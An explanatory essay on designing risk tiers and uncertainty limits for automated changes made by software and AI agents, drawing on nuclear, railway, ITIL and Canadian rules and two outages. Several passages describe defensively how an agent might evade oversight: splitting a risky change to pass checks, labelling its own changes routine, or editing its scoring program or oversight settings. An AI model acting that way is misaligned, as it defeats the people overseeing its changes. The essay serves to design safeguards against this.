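# Risk Tiers and Uncertainty Thresholds for Automated Changes to Systems

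## What has to be decided before a system may change things by itself

An automated change is an alteration to a working system that software proposes and can carry out itself. Examples include a monitoring program restarting a stalled server, an AI agent (a program built around an AI model that acts on other systems as well as producing text) rewriting a firewall rule, and a plant controller moving the set point of a valve. The word "change" is deliberately broad and also covers actions such as deleting an account that nobody seems to use. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly (quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*).

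The traditional safeguard is to have a person make or approve each change. This stops working when software proposes changes faster than people can read them, a problem made familiar by the growth of machine-written code at companies such as Meta. Someone then has to decide in advance which changes may go ahead unsupervised.

### The possible rulings

A gate enforces such a decision by letting a change through, blocking it or sending it to a person. Four rulings cover nearly every case. "Proceed" means that the change runs and is logged. "Proceed and report" means that the change runs and a named person is told promptly, which is of little use unless that person can still undo it. "Wait for approval" means that the software prepares the change and a person decides whether it runs. "Never automate", the strictest ruling, means that the software may advise but a person must make the change,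 however low the estimated risk.

Permission is decided for each change rather than for the software that proposes it. The same agent might be allowed to restart test servers freely but have to wait for approval before changing a firewall.

### Severity, likelihood, and the evidence for the likelihood

Three quantities affect the choice of ruling, and people often confuse them: how bad a failure would be, how likely it is, and how good the evidence for that likelihood is. The classic treatment comes from nuclear risk analysis, in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario i becomes a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of description, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula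 "probability times consequence" because it loses information. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 1-in-5 chance of losing $500 both come to $100, yet few organisations would treat them alike.

If the same action were taken a great many times, it would fail with some frequency, φ. Nobody has yet observed φ, so the analyst uses the available evidence to draw a probability curve, p(φ), over its possible values. The curve is narrow where experience is plentiful and wide where it is scarce.

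Two software patches each have an estimated 0.1% chance of failing on any one laptop. One is of a familiar type that an organisation has applied 10,000 times with 10 failures, so a standard 95% interval puts the true failure rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The other is of a new type with no history. An engineer thinks there is a 99% chance that it is harmless and a 1% chance that it clashes with some setting on the laptops, in which case it would fail on 10% of them, so its estimated chance of failure is also 0.1% (1% of 10%).

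If each patch is applied to 1,000 laptops, the expected number of failures is one for both. With the familiar patch, the actual number will probably be between zero and three, and even if the true failure rate is 0.18%, the chance of ten or more failures is roughly 1 in 50,000. With the novel patch, there is a 1% chance of about 100 failures, and otherwise there will almost certainly be none. If each failure costs $20,000, the expected cost is $20,000 for both patches, but the novel patch has a 1% chance of costing about $2 million.

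For a single laptop, this difference doesn't need a limit of its own, because the 0.1% already includes the engineer's ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick calculate the probability of failure on the next try by averaging φ over the curve p(φ), and the average is the same for both patches. Somebody who cares only about the average loss on one machine, and who can learn nothing more before acting, has no reason to treat the patches differently.

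Automation rarely meets those conditions. It repeats the same action, so one mistaken belief about the novel patch affects all 1,000 laptops, and they fail together. A review is also more useful for the novel patch, because a reviewer who inspects the settings may be able to establish whether the clash exists, but is unlikely to learn much about the familiar patch that 10,000 cases have not already shown. The engineer's 99% may also be wrong, and there is no record to check it against. Tightening the limit on estimated risk does not help, because both patches have the same estimated risk and any limit that stops one stops the other. Separating them requires a second limit, the uncertainty tolerance, which sets how unsure the risk estimate may be before the change goes to a reviewer, even if the estimate itself is low enough.

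### Levels of automation and standing approvals

The idea that a machine's freedom to act comes in degrees is older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefit of an autonomous machine without building one. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace current scales for AI agents to that list. The table compares the levels, in the condensed form most later authors use, with the four rulings.

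| Level | What the computer does | Nearest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Never automate |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion | Never automate (advice only) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Wait for approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Between "wait for approval" and "proceed and report" |
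| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Proceed and report |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request, or only if the computer's own rules call for it | Proceed |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Proceed |

At level 6, a change runs unless somebody objects within a set time, such as ten minutes. This resembles approval, but the change will run at three in the morning even if nobody is awake to object. It is safer to count such a change as unattended unless someone is on duty to veto it.

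The list has drawn much criticism. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", that later researchers applied it to whole activities, and that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took it. They add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if you define its task narrowly enough. This matters for anyone writing limits, because an agent that splits one risky change into twenty trivial ones can pass twenty checks, so the limit has to apply to the change as a whole.

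The levels lacked a rule for choosing among them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) supplied part of one. It allowed separate functions of a system, such as gathering information and taking action, to have different levels of automation. Its criteria for choosing a level included how reliable the automation was and how serious its consequences could be.

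The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors standard, turned this kind of reasoning into a design rule. It held that automation should go no further than suggesting an action (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, and it allowed high levels of automation where both were fairly low. Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) has since superseded that wording. The 2003 rule is notable for naming both quantities so early, but it put no number on either and didn't settle mixed cases, such as a dangerous task that is well understood or a novel patch that is probably harmless.

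ITIL, a framework for managing IT services, distinguishes "normal" changes, which are assessed and approved each time, from "standard" changes, which are approved in advance. Metro State University's *Change Management* policy lists what makes a change standard: a defined trigger; tasks that are well known, documented and proven; authority given beforehand; and a risk that is usually low. ServiceNow's *Change types* also calls for repeatable steps and a proven history. Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* explains that a standard change can skip case-by-case approval because the process behind it has already been through risk assessment.

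This arrangement is almost what automated changes need. The approval covers a class of changes, and the word "proven" serves as an uncertainty limit, though how many successes count as proof is left to local judgement. The weak point is that a person or system must judge whether a given change belongs to the approved class. When an agent both proposes a change and labels it routine, the label needs a check from outside the agent.

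### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that greater autonomy is not an inevitable result of greater ability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent takes the lead. An approver is involved only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs but can control the agent only through an emergency off-switch.

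Their central claim is that a developer can choose among these levels of autonomy without changing the model, the tools or the environment. The developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised all day if its only tool is a calculator. The calculator example also separates autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which an agent's tools can expand or limit. An organisation can therefore control both what the agent can reach and when it has to stop for a person.

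The claim seems right, and it is mainly useful for preventing people from inferring too much from a model's improvement. A better model may well justify a lower estimate of the chance of failure, but it does not make a given failure less harmful. The estimate may also be less certain than before until the new model has a record on the task.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at ExxonMobil that are each permitted one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but the company keeps it under human supervision because a bad repair can corrupt the data systems downstream. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision but is only permitted to advise, because installing wrongly sized equipment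 in a well cannot be fully undone. Both decisions look sensible, but the flowchart behind them depends on the question "Is the risk acceptable?", and to answer it the paper refers readers to whatever risk assessment they already use. Feng and colleagues similarly list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

### The hospital example

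An invented example shows what filling in that box involves. A hospital group runs an AI agent that proposes 2,000 changes a month to its computer systems. The figures are made up and rounded to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates of what real hospitals lose.

| Tier | Type of change | Changes a month | Harm if one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restarts of test servers | 900 | $500 |
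| B | Patches to office laptops | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| C | Firewall changes | 90 | $1,000,000 |
| D | Patches to the server that runs the infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins | 10 | Patients could die |

A human review costs $40, so reviewing every change would cost $80,000 a month, or $960,000 a year. That is slightly less than the loss from a single bad firewall change. Tiers A and B make up 95% of the changes, and only the ten changes in tier D could cause deaths.

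Classifying the agent as a whole would not help the group much. The framework of Liu and colleagues scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, among them autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius" (the scale of potential harm), and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, so that averaging cannot hide one severe danger. That is a sound precaution. But the pump server alone would send this agent to the top tier, and the 900 test-server restarts would go with it. None of the twelve dimensions, moreover, is the chance that a particular change will fail, or the evidence for that chance. The group needs limits for each class of change, and it can reach them in roughly this order:

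1. Sort the changes into consequence tiers, classes that group changes by the harm they could do if they went wrong. The table above is a first attempt.
2. Set a risk tolerance for each tier, the amount of expected or possible harm that the responsible body accepts over a stated period. Nuclear regulators have long done something similar for changes to power plants.
3. Derive a risk threshold from the tolerance and from the costs of error and review. The threshold is the highest estimated chance of harm at which a change in the tier may proceed without approval.
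4. Estimate the risk of each change, and fix the uncertainty tolerance. Many tools supply only a risk score, a number that ranks changes by how likely they are to cause harm. It is not a probability until calibration has brought stated probabilities into agreement with observed frequencies.
5. Build a gate that enforces both limits, and that the agent cannot talk its way past.
6. Decide who rules on the changes that the gate holds back, and whether that reviewer has the time and knowledge to catch a bad one.
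7. Gather enough evidence to show that a class of changes can run unattended, starting with classes where a mistake is cheap.
8. Revise the limits as results come in, and after any incident.

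## Sorting changes by the harm they could do

Sorting changes into consequence tiers before estimating likelihoods makes sense because the possible harm depends mostly on what a change touches, while the chance of failure varies from one change to the next and shifts as evidence comes in. An organisation can therefore set its tiers in advance and use the gate to look up each change's tier. Tiers should be based on the worst credible harm, because the usual result of a bad patch is only a reboot and an annoyed user.

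### What makes one failure worse than another

Severity is the obvious criterion. It can be measured in money unless someone could be hurt, in which case the scale needs a separate step. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs changes to railways, distinguishes a "critical" accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, from a "catastrophic" one, which typically affects many and kills several. It requires assessors to use the "credible worst-case scenario". Without the word "credible", every change would reach the top tier, since even restarting a test server could in principle start a fire. The assessor may count safety barriers, but only those outside the system under assessment, such as an infusion pump with a built-in dose limit. This rightly excludes a check performed by the agent that proposes the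 change, because one fault could spoil both the change and the check.

Reversibility is separate from the size of a change. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) contrasts a large order that the buyer can still cancel with a trivial message posted publicly under someone's name, which nobody can fully take back. Practical signs of reversibility include whether the change can be undone automatically, how long that option lasts, and whether outsiders will already have seen the result. Undoing a change may still leave the harm in place. For example, an administrator can restore a firewall rule in a minute but cannot recall patient records that someone copied while the rule was wrong.

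Another criterion is the amount affected at once, often called the blast radius. Liu and colleagues grade it from a single user, through a team or department, to a whole enterprise or the public. Automation makes this criterion easy to get wrong because people tend to estimate the cost of failures one at a time. A $20,000 laptop failure looks minor beside a $1,000,000 firewall error, but a faulty patch that caused the same failure on all 1,000 of the hospital's laptops would cost $20 million.

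The damage also depends on how soon somebody would notice the problem. The railway regulation treats an inability to monitor a change and intervene as a reason for closer scrutiny. A faulty firewall change might block traffic that staff need, which they would report within minutes, or allow traffic that should be blocked, which could go unnoticed for months. The change's tier has to reflect the failure that would go unnoticed.

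The last criterion is who bears the harm. A hospital may risk $500 of its own budget on a test server, but a patient who receives the wrong dose did not agree to the risk and gains little from the saved review. Bahidika puts actions that affect third parties without their consent in a top tier of actions that an agent may not take on its own authority. Taken literally, this would cover many ordinary changes to shared services. It seems more workable to use a narrower rule that puts any change with a credible route to physical injury in the top tier, whatever the financial loss.

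The other four criteria can feed a single rough estimate of harm:

H = h × n × t + F

Here h is the loss per affected machine per hour, n the number of machines, t the hours until someone has found and repaired the fault, and F the part of the loss that repair cannot undo. Suppose a bad setting costs $25 an hour on each of 400 terminals. The loss is $100,000 if staff take ten hours to find and repair it, and $10,000 if they take one. If the setting also exposed confidential records, F could exceed either amount. The formula is crude, but to use it the assessor must write down n and t, which a price per failure does not show.

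### Classifying the action, the object or the source

Many schemes for AI agents assign tiers by type of action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends "autonomous", "notify" and "approve" tiers. The tier depends on the action's impact and reversibility, and a gateway enforces it before the agent can act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also sorts actions into tiers. In Bahidika's examples from software work, an agent may read a code repository freely, must notify someone when it proposes a code change, and needs approval to merge that change into the main version.

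Sorting changes by type of action is attractive because a gate can usually identify the type from the command. But the same action can do very different amounts of harm on different systems. A restart that is harmless on a test server could be lethal on the server that runs infusion pumps.

Classifying the object solves that problem, but the organisation then needs an accurate inventory of its objects and what depends on each one. If the inventory misses a dependency, the object's tier may be too low. A database that looks like a minor internal tool may supply a file to every machine the company runs, as Cloudflare discovered in 2025.

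A third option is to classify changes by their source, meaning the vendor, employee or agent that proposes them. Organisations already grant trust this way, but a trusted source, like a better model, makes errors less likely without making them less harmful. Its good record should therefore count in the estimate of risk but not lower the tier. The source does affect the tier when it determines how far a change's effects can spread. Liu and colleagues, for example, assign a group of agents the highest tier of any member, reasoning that a high-risk agent can spread its effects through a low-risk one.

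Each entry on the list should probably pair an action with an object. "Read the log on the pump server" and "patch the pump server" then have separate entries, as do "restart a test server" and "connect a test server to the internet". A pair that isn't on the list should go to the top tier until someone classifies it. Any edit to the list itself should also go to the top tier. Bahidika similarly forbids agents to modify their own oversight settings.

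Even careful people will disagree about which tier some entries belong in. Bahidika applied the four-tier framework to 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The database's three annotators had agreement on tiers ranging from 0.58 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable but far from unanimous, even though the annotators were judging events that had already happened. People who assign tiers beforehand have less information, which is a reason to put doubtful cases in the higher-risk tier.

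### The European test for railway changes

Railways have had to decide for years which changes deserve a full safety assessment. Under the European Commission's regulation, in its 2015 consolidated text, the decision falls to the "proposer", such as a train operator, the manager of the track or a manufacturer. Where no national rule settles the matter, the proposer first considers whether the change affects safety at all. If it does not, the regulation's risk management process is unnecessary. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant", on six criteria:

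- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case, allowing for outside barriers.
- **Novelty:** what is new to the railway sector, and also what is new to the organisation making the change.
- **Complexity** of the change.
- **Monitoring:** the inability to watch the change throughout the system's life and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** the inability to go back to the earlier system.
- **Additionality:** the significance of the change once the proposer takes into account all recent safety-related changes to the same system that were not judged significant.

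If the change is not significant, the proposer keeps documents that justify the decision and, as the European Commission explains in the preamble, applies its own safety method. If the change is significant, the proposer must carry out the full process of identifying hazards and assessing and controlling risks. An assessment body examines how the proposer applied the process and the results, and delivers a safety assessment report. The body may be part of the proposer's organisation, provided it is independent and competent.

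Much of this transfers well to automated changes. The second half of the novelty criterion is particularly useful, since a widely installed patch can still be new to one hospital. But novelty and complexity affect the chance of failure, and how well anyone can estimate it, more than they affect the harm. Including them does little damage when experts are making a single yes-or-no decision. An organisation that intends to set numerical limits should leave them out of the tier and count them later, so that it doesn't count them twice.

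The regulation also does not weight the six criteria, and the proposer judges its own change. That may work for a railway company, whose staff sign the justification and can be held responsible for it, but an agent's changes need to be rated using a list that the agent cannot edit.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses four levels of harm instead of a yes-or-no test. It covers federal systems that make, or help make, administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. It classifies whole systems rather than single changes, but few official documents tie levels of harm so explicitly to human involvement. The table gives the main requirements of the 2023 version.

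| Level | Expected impact | Who makes the decision | Outside experts who review the system | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | At least one | None |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
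| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | At least two | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The government's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at level III and above. For levels I and II, it proposed that people also take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system, and that an assistant deputy minister approve the system.

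A questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, determines the level. Its May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% deducted from its risk score. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the available risk points, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV anything higher.

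Adding up points can dilute a grave harm. The questions on impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests, reversibility and duration, account for 52 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum on all of them and nothing elsewhere would score 31%, which is level II. This case is extreme, because real projects will also score points in other areas. The mitigation deduction can also move a project across the most important line, from level III to level II, by reducing a risk score of 55% to about 47%. The mitigations include consultation, privacy measures and data quality. However good these are, they don't make an irreversible decision reversible. The railway rule is stricter, since it counts only barriers outside the system, and seems the better model.

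The tool also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the answer. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes live, which gives them a chance to correct an early guess. A gate that handles thousands of changes may not reassess them, so its default should be the highest-scoring answer. For example, if a hospital does not know what depends on a server, that server should be in a high tier until somebody finds out.

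### Why risk matrices can rank hazards wrongly

Many organisations would reach at this point for a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a colour or rating in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that such a grid can put hazards in the wrong order. His simplest case has only four cells. Probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. A hazard is "high" if both exceed 0.5, "low" if both fall below it, and "medium" otherwise. Now take hazards whose probability equals 0.75 minus their consequence, so that the worse ones are rarer. Three points on that line will do:

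| Hazard | Probability | Consequence | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The "low" hazard has more than twice the expected harm of either "medium" one. Everywhere on that line, medium hazards have an expected harm below 0.125 and low hazards have one above it. Anyone who used the ratings to choose between a medium and a low hazard would therefore be wrong every time, and would do better choosing at random.

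The result depends on more severe failures being less likely. Unfortunately, this is common in computer operations, where minor failures happen weekly and ruinous ones perhaps once a decade.

Defenders of matrices reply that a matrix exists to start a discussion, and that a rough grid a whole committee can read is more useful than a precise figure nobody has the data for. They also argue that expected harm is the wrong measure. An organisation may reasonably worry more about a rare disaster than its expected harm suggests, as Kaplan and Garrick's objection to "probability times consequence" allows. That would justify the table's rating of the rare, severe hazard, but not its rating of the frequent, mild one.

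Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) offers the most practical reply, which is to use logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Suppose each step is a factor of ten on both axes and the rating is the sum of the two step numbers. Two hazards with neighbouring ratings can still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their risks differ by less than a factor of ten. Hazards two ratings apart are always in the right order.

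These replies support using the matrix to guide discussion, but they give less support for using it in a gate, which acts on the rating without any discussion. It is safer to base tiers on harm alone and keep likelihood as a number for as long as possible. Harm tiers also lose information, since one tier might run from $10,000 to $1,000,000, but nobody has to guess how severity and likelihood were combined into a colour.

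### Two outages that began with a data file

Two large technology companies suffered failures, one in July 2024 and the other in November 2025, that their usual precautions for program code might have contained. Both companies had a faster process for releasing data than for releasing code.

CrowdStrike sells security software whose "sensor" runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike put new sensor code through automated and manual tests, then released it to its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, "Rapid Response Content", was configuration data that told the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike ran it through an automated validator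 and then sent it to customers without a staged release or the option to stay behind.

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company released such a file and Windows machines began to crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a definition, introduced with the February version of the sensor, that declared 21 input fields when the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every test and every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the July entries was the first with a specific value in that field. The validator, which was written for 21 inputs, passed the file. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of its input list, which crashed the machine.

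CrowdStrike reversed the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. On 29 July, ten days later, the company reported that about 99% of Windows sensors were online compared with before the update. The change was quickly reversible only if reversal means withdrawing the file rather than restoring customers' machines.

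The file's risk tier should depend on where the sensor read it, which was a place where a mistake could stop the computer. The company accurately describes the file as configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver", but that doesn't lower the risk. Among its reasons for trusting the July entries, the company cites four earlier entries of the same type that it had released without trouble. That record was misleading because all four had left the dangerous field untouched.

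The failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, happened on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that one of its systems uses machine learning to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model depends on a file listing the traits it considers. A database query rebuilt that file every five minutes, and the company's systems automatically sent each version to the entire network without human approval.

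At 11:05 UTC engineers changed permissions on the database as part of a gradual rollout meant to improve security. The change made extra tables visible to the query, which did not specify a database, so the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most the receiving software would accept. The software failed instead of rejecting the file, and customers' websites began to return errors at 11:28.

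The permission change was cautious if judged only by its direct effect on the database, but its output reached the whole network within minutes. The gradual rollout even made the fault harder to find. The query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the network recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the team was not confident of the cause until 13:37, and the main disruption lasted until 14:30. In estimates of t, the time to trace a failure to the change that caused it can therefore matter far more than the time to notice it.

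Both companies had a reason for haste, because attackers change tactics quickly and a late defence may be useless. That is a reason to make the checks faster, but it does not make a failure less harmful. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for this content and given customers control over when they receive it. Cloudflare has built a system called Snapstone that applies gradual release, health monitoring and automatic reversal to configuration by default. It says teams could previously do this only with considerable effort and did not do it consistently. We cannot infer from two failures how often a fast path for data does no harm, but they do show that "it is only configuration" is a poor reason to put a change in a low tier.

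### Low-tier actions that combine

The CrowdStrike failure required both a miscount from February and a file from July. Assigning tiers to changes one at a time will miss such combinations. Bahidika calls it "tier laundering" when actions that each qualify for a low tier add up to a result that belongs in a higher one. Despite the name, an agent can do this unintentionally while working through a list of routine tasks.

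Some combinations of changes are risky because of their number, such as the same patch going to many laptops, and a running total can catch them. The railway regulation's additionality criterion applies this principle by judging each new change together with the recent ones that passed as minor. For automated changes, the gate could keep a ledger of every low-tier change not yet confirmed to have worked, add up the possible losses, and assign the next change to the tier that the total falls in. The gate would remove a change from the ledger once a check confirmed that the change had worked.

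Adding up dollar losses will not reveal every harmful combination of changes. Suppose that the hospital's pharmacy has twelve laptops, which the inventory lists as office machines. If one restarts for a patch, a pharmacist can move to the next desk, but if all twelve restart together, nobody can check prescriptions, and a patient may get the wrong drug. The ledger would show an unremarkable total of 12 × $20,000 = $240,000. Catching this requires a rule about the shared service, for example that any request that would put more than three of the laptops out of action at once goes to the top tier.

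Sequences of changes are even harder to sort. An agent might copy patient records to a test server to reproduce a fault, and later open the same server to an outside contractor. Each step could look routine. A workable defence is to let an object's tier change with its contents. Once the test server holds patient records, it takes on their tier, and opening it is no longer a minor change.

All these rules depend on a ledger that covers every agent and every person who can change the system, which is a good reason to keep it at the gate and outside the agents' control. The rules also need a time window. They will miss an unlucky sequence of changes if the window is too short, but if it is too long, so many changes will accumulate in the ledger that everything goes to a reviewer. The railway regulation specifies only "recent", and there is probably no general answer. Removing changes from the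 ledger as checks confirm them at least bases the window on evidence instead of elapsed time.

### Tiers for the hospital

The hospital group's four classes of change can now become four tiers, with boundaries that say where a new kind of change would go.

| Tier | Worst credible harm | Usual members | What moves a change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under $10,000 | Restarts of test servers | Live data on the server, or a live system that depends on it |
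| B | $10,000 to just under $1,000,000 | Patches to office laptops | Fifty or more laptops with unconfirmed patches; too many machines from one service down together |
| C | $1,000,000 or more, with no credible route to injury | Firewall changes | A rule that affects traffic to the pumps or other clinical equipment |
| D | Injury or death, whatever the cost | Patches to the infusion-pump server | Already the top tier |

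The limit of fifty laptops follows from the $1,000,000 boundary. At $20,000 each, 49 unconfirmed patches put $980,000 at risk, and the fiftieth brings the total to $1,000,000. The agent can still patch all 1,000 laptops in a month without leaving tier B if it works in groups of fewer than fifty and waits until each group is confirmed to work before starting the next. The same rule applies at the lower boundary, where twenty unconfirmed restarts of test servers, at $500 each, reach $10,000 and count as tier B.

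Firewall changes need inspection more than any other class. Most of the 90 a month belong in tier C, but a rule that cuts the pumps off from their server could injure someone, and at the gate it would look much like the others. The hospital therefore has to mark the pump network in its inventory so that any rule touching it goes to tier D automatically. If the inventory lists the pumps in the wrong place, the tier will be wrong too, and no later estimate of likelihood will correct it.

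## Setting how much risk each tier may carry

After sorting its changes into tiers, an organisation has to turn its attitude to risk into a risk tolerance for each tier, because a gate cannot apply a statement such as "we have a low appetite for risk".

US nuclear regulation shows how to make the conversion and where it requires judgement. The 1986 safety goals of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, came with health objectives that set the acceptable risk from nuclear plants at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Severe accidents are too rare to check such a goal by counting deaths, so the NRC chose two substitute measures that engineers can calculate. Core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the core, stands in for the risk of dying of cancer later. Large early release frequency covers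 only accidents that rapidly release radioactive material before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect, and stands in for the risk of early death. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets guidelines for how much a change to a plant may add to each frequency.

These rules are a useful model for automated changes because the NRC had to decide when a change can go ahead without its review, and it published its reasons. The NRC wrote them for changes that people propose, and they do not govern AI agents.

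### Changes that a nuclear plant may make without asking

The operator of a nuclear plant describes the plant, and the accidents it must withstand, in a document called the final safety analysis report. Under section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change what the report describes without asking the NRC first, on two conditions. The change must not require an amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence, and it must not meet any of eight criteria. According to the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the rule, the operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

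1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already evaluated;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
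6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material; or
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report used.

The operator must keep a written evaluation of why each change did not need an amendment, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

A change that meets none of the criteria can still be unsafe. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, stresses this in *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024), explaining that the rule only separates the changes an operator can make alone from those the NRC must review first. The threshold in a gate serves the same limited purpose. A patch below it may still be a bad idea, and the system's owner is still responsible for it.

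Under the criteria, an operator may make a known accident slightly more likely, but there is no "minimal" allowance for creating a new type of accident. This works as an uncertainty limit because the existing analysis does not cover new types of accident. An automated gate could apply the same limit by sending any change that introduces a new way of failing to a reviewer, whatever its estimated risk.

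Without the criterion about methods, an operator might revise its analysis, update the safety report, and later conclude that a change to the plant needed no approval because the revised analysis still gave acceptable results. The NRC explained this in the Federal Register (1999) when it revised the rule. An agent that is free to adjust the program that scores its own changes could do the same. Any change to how an organisation estimates risk should therefore need approval, even if nothing else about the system changes.

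### What "minimal" means

Before 1999 an operator needed approval for a change if the probability of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, this rule applied even to changes with no practical effect on safety, and the NRC concluded that it burdened the industry without clear benefit. The replacement standard, "more than a minimal increase", is qualitative, and operators can apply it without calculating anything.

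Under the NRC's guidance, a change must keep an accident in its existing frequency class, for example "not expected during the life of the plant", but this is not enough by itself because the classes are broad. A change that invalidates a commitment to redundancy, such as having two separate pumps for the same job, is more than minimal. Replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one is usually acceptable if the new valve meets the same requirements and cannot fail in a way that the analysis does not cover.

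The NRC refused to let operators use up the whole margin between the calculated consequences of an accident and the regulatory limit. Most commenters favoured an option allowing increases of up to 10% of the gap between the calculated radiation dose and the regulatory guideline. If the guideline were 25 units and the calculated dose 5, the dose could rise by up to 2 units. The next increase would come out of the remaining 18, so it could be at most 1.8. A series of such increases can never reach the guideline, but seven at full size would use up more than half of the original margin.

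Under the guidance, the operator need not count a change as an increase in probability if the uncertainties are so large that nobody can reasonably conclude that the probability has changed. This rule would be dangerous in an automated gate because it favours going ahead when the effect of a change is unknown. It may be tolerable at a nuclear plant, where the designs are conservative, engineers write an evaluation for each change, and new types of accident need approval anyway. An agent's novel patch has none of these protections, so the gate should instead hold a change when nobody can tell whether it adds risk.

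### The acceptance regions of Regulatory Guide 1.174

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes that need the NRC's approval and that the operator supports with a probabilistic risk assessment. Such an assessment models how combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events could lead to an accident, and how often. The NRC compares the results with three regions. The figures are frequencies per reactor per year.

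| Region | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III (very small) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| II (small) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ for core damage, or 10⁻⁵ for large early release |
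| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Would not normally consider it |

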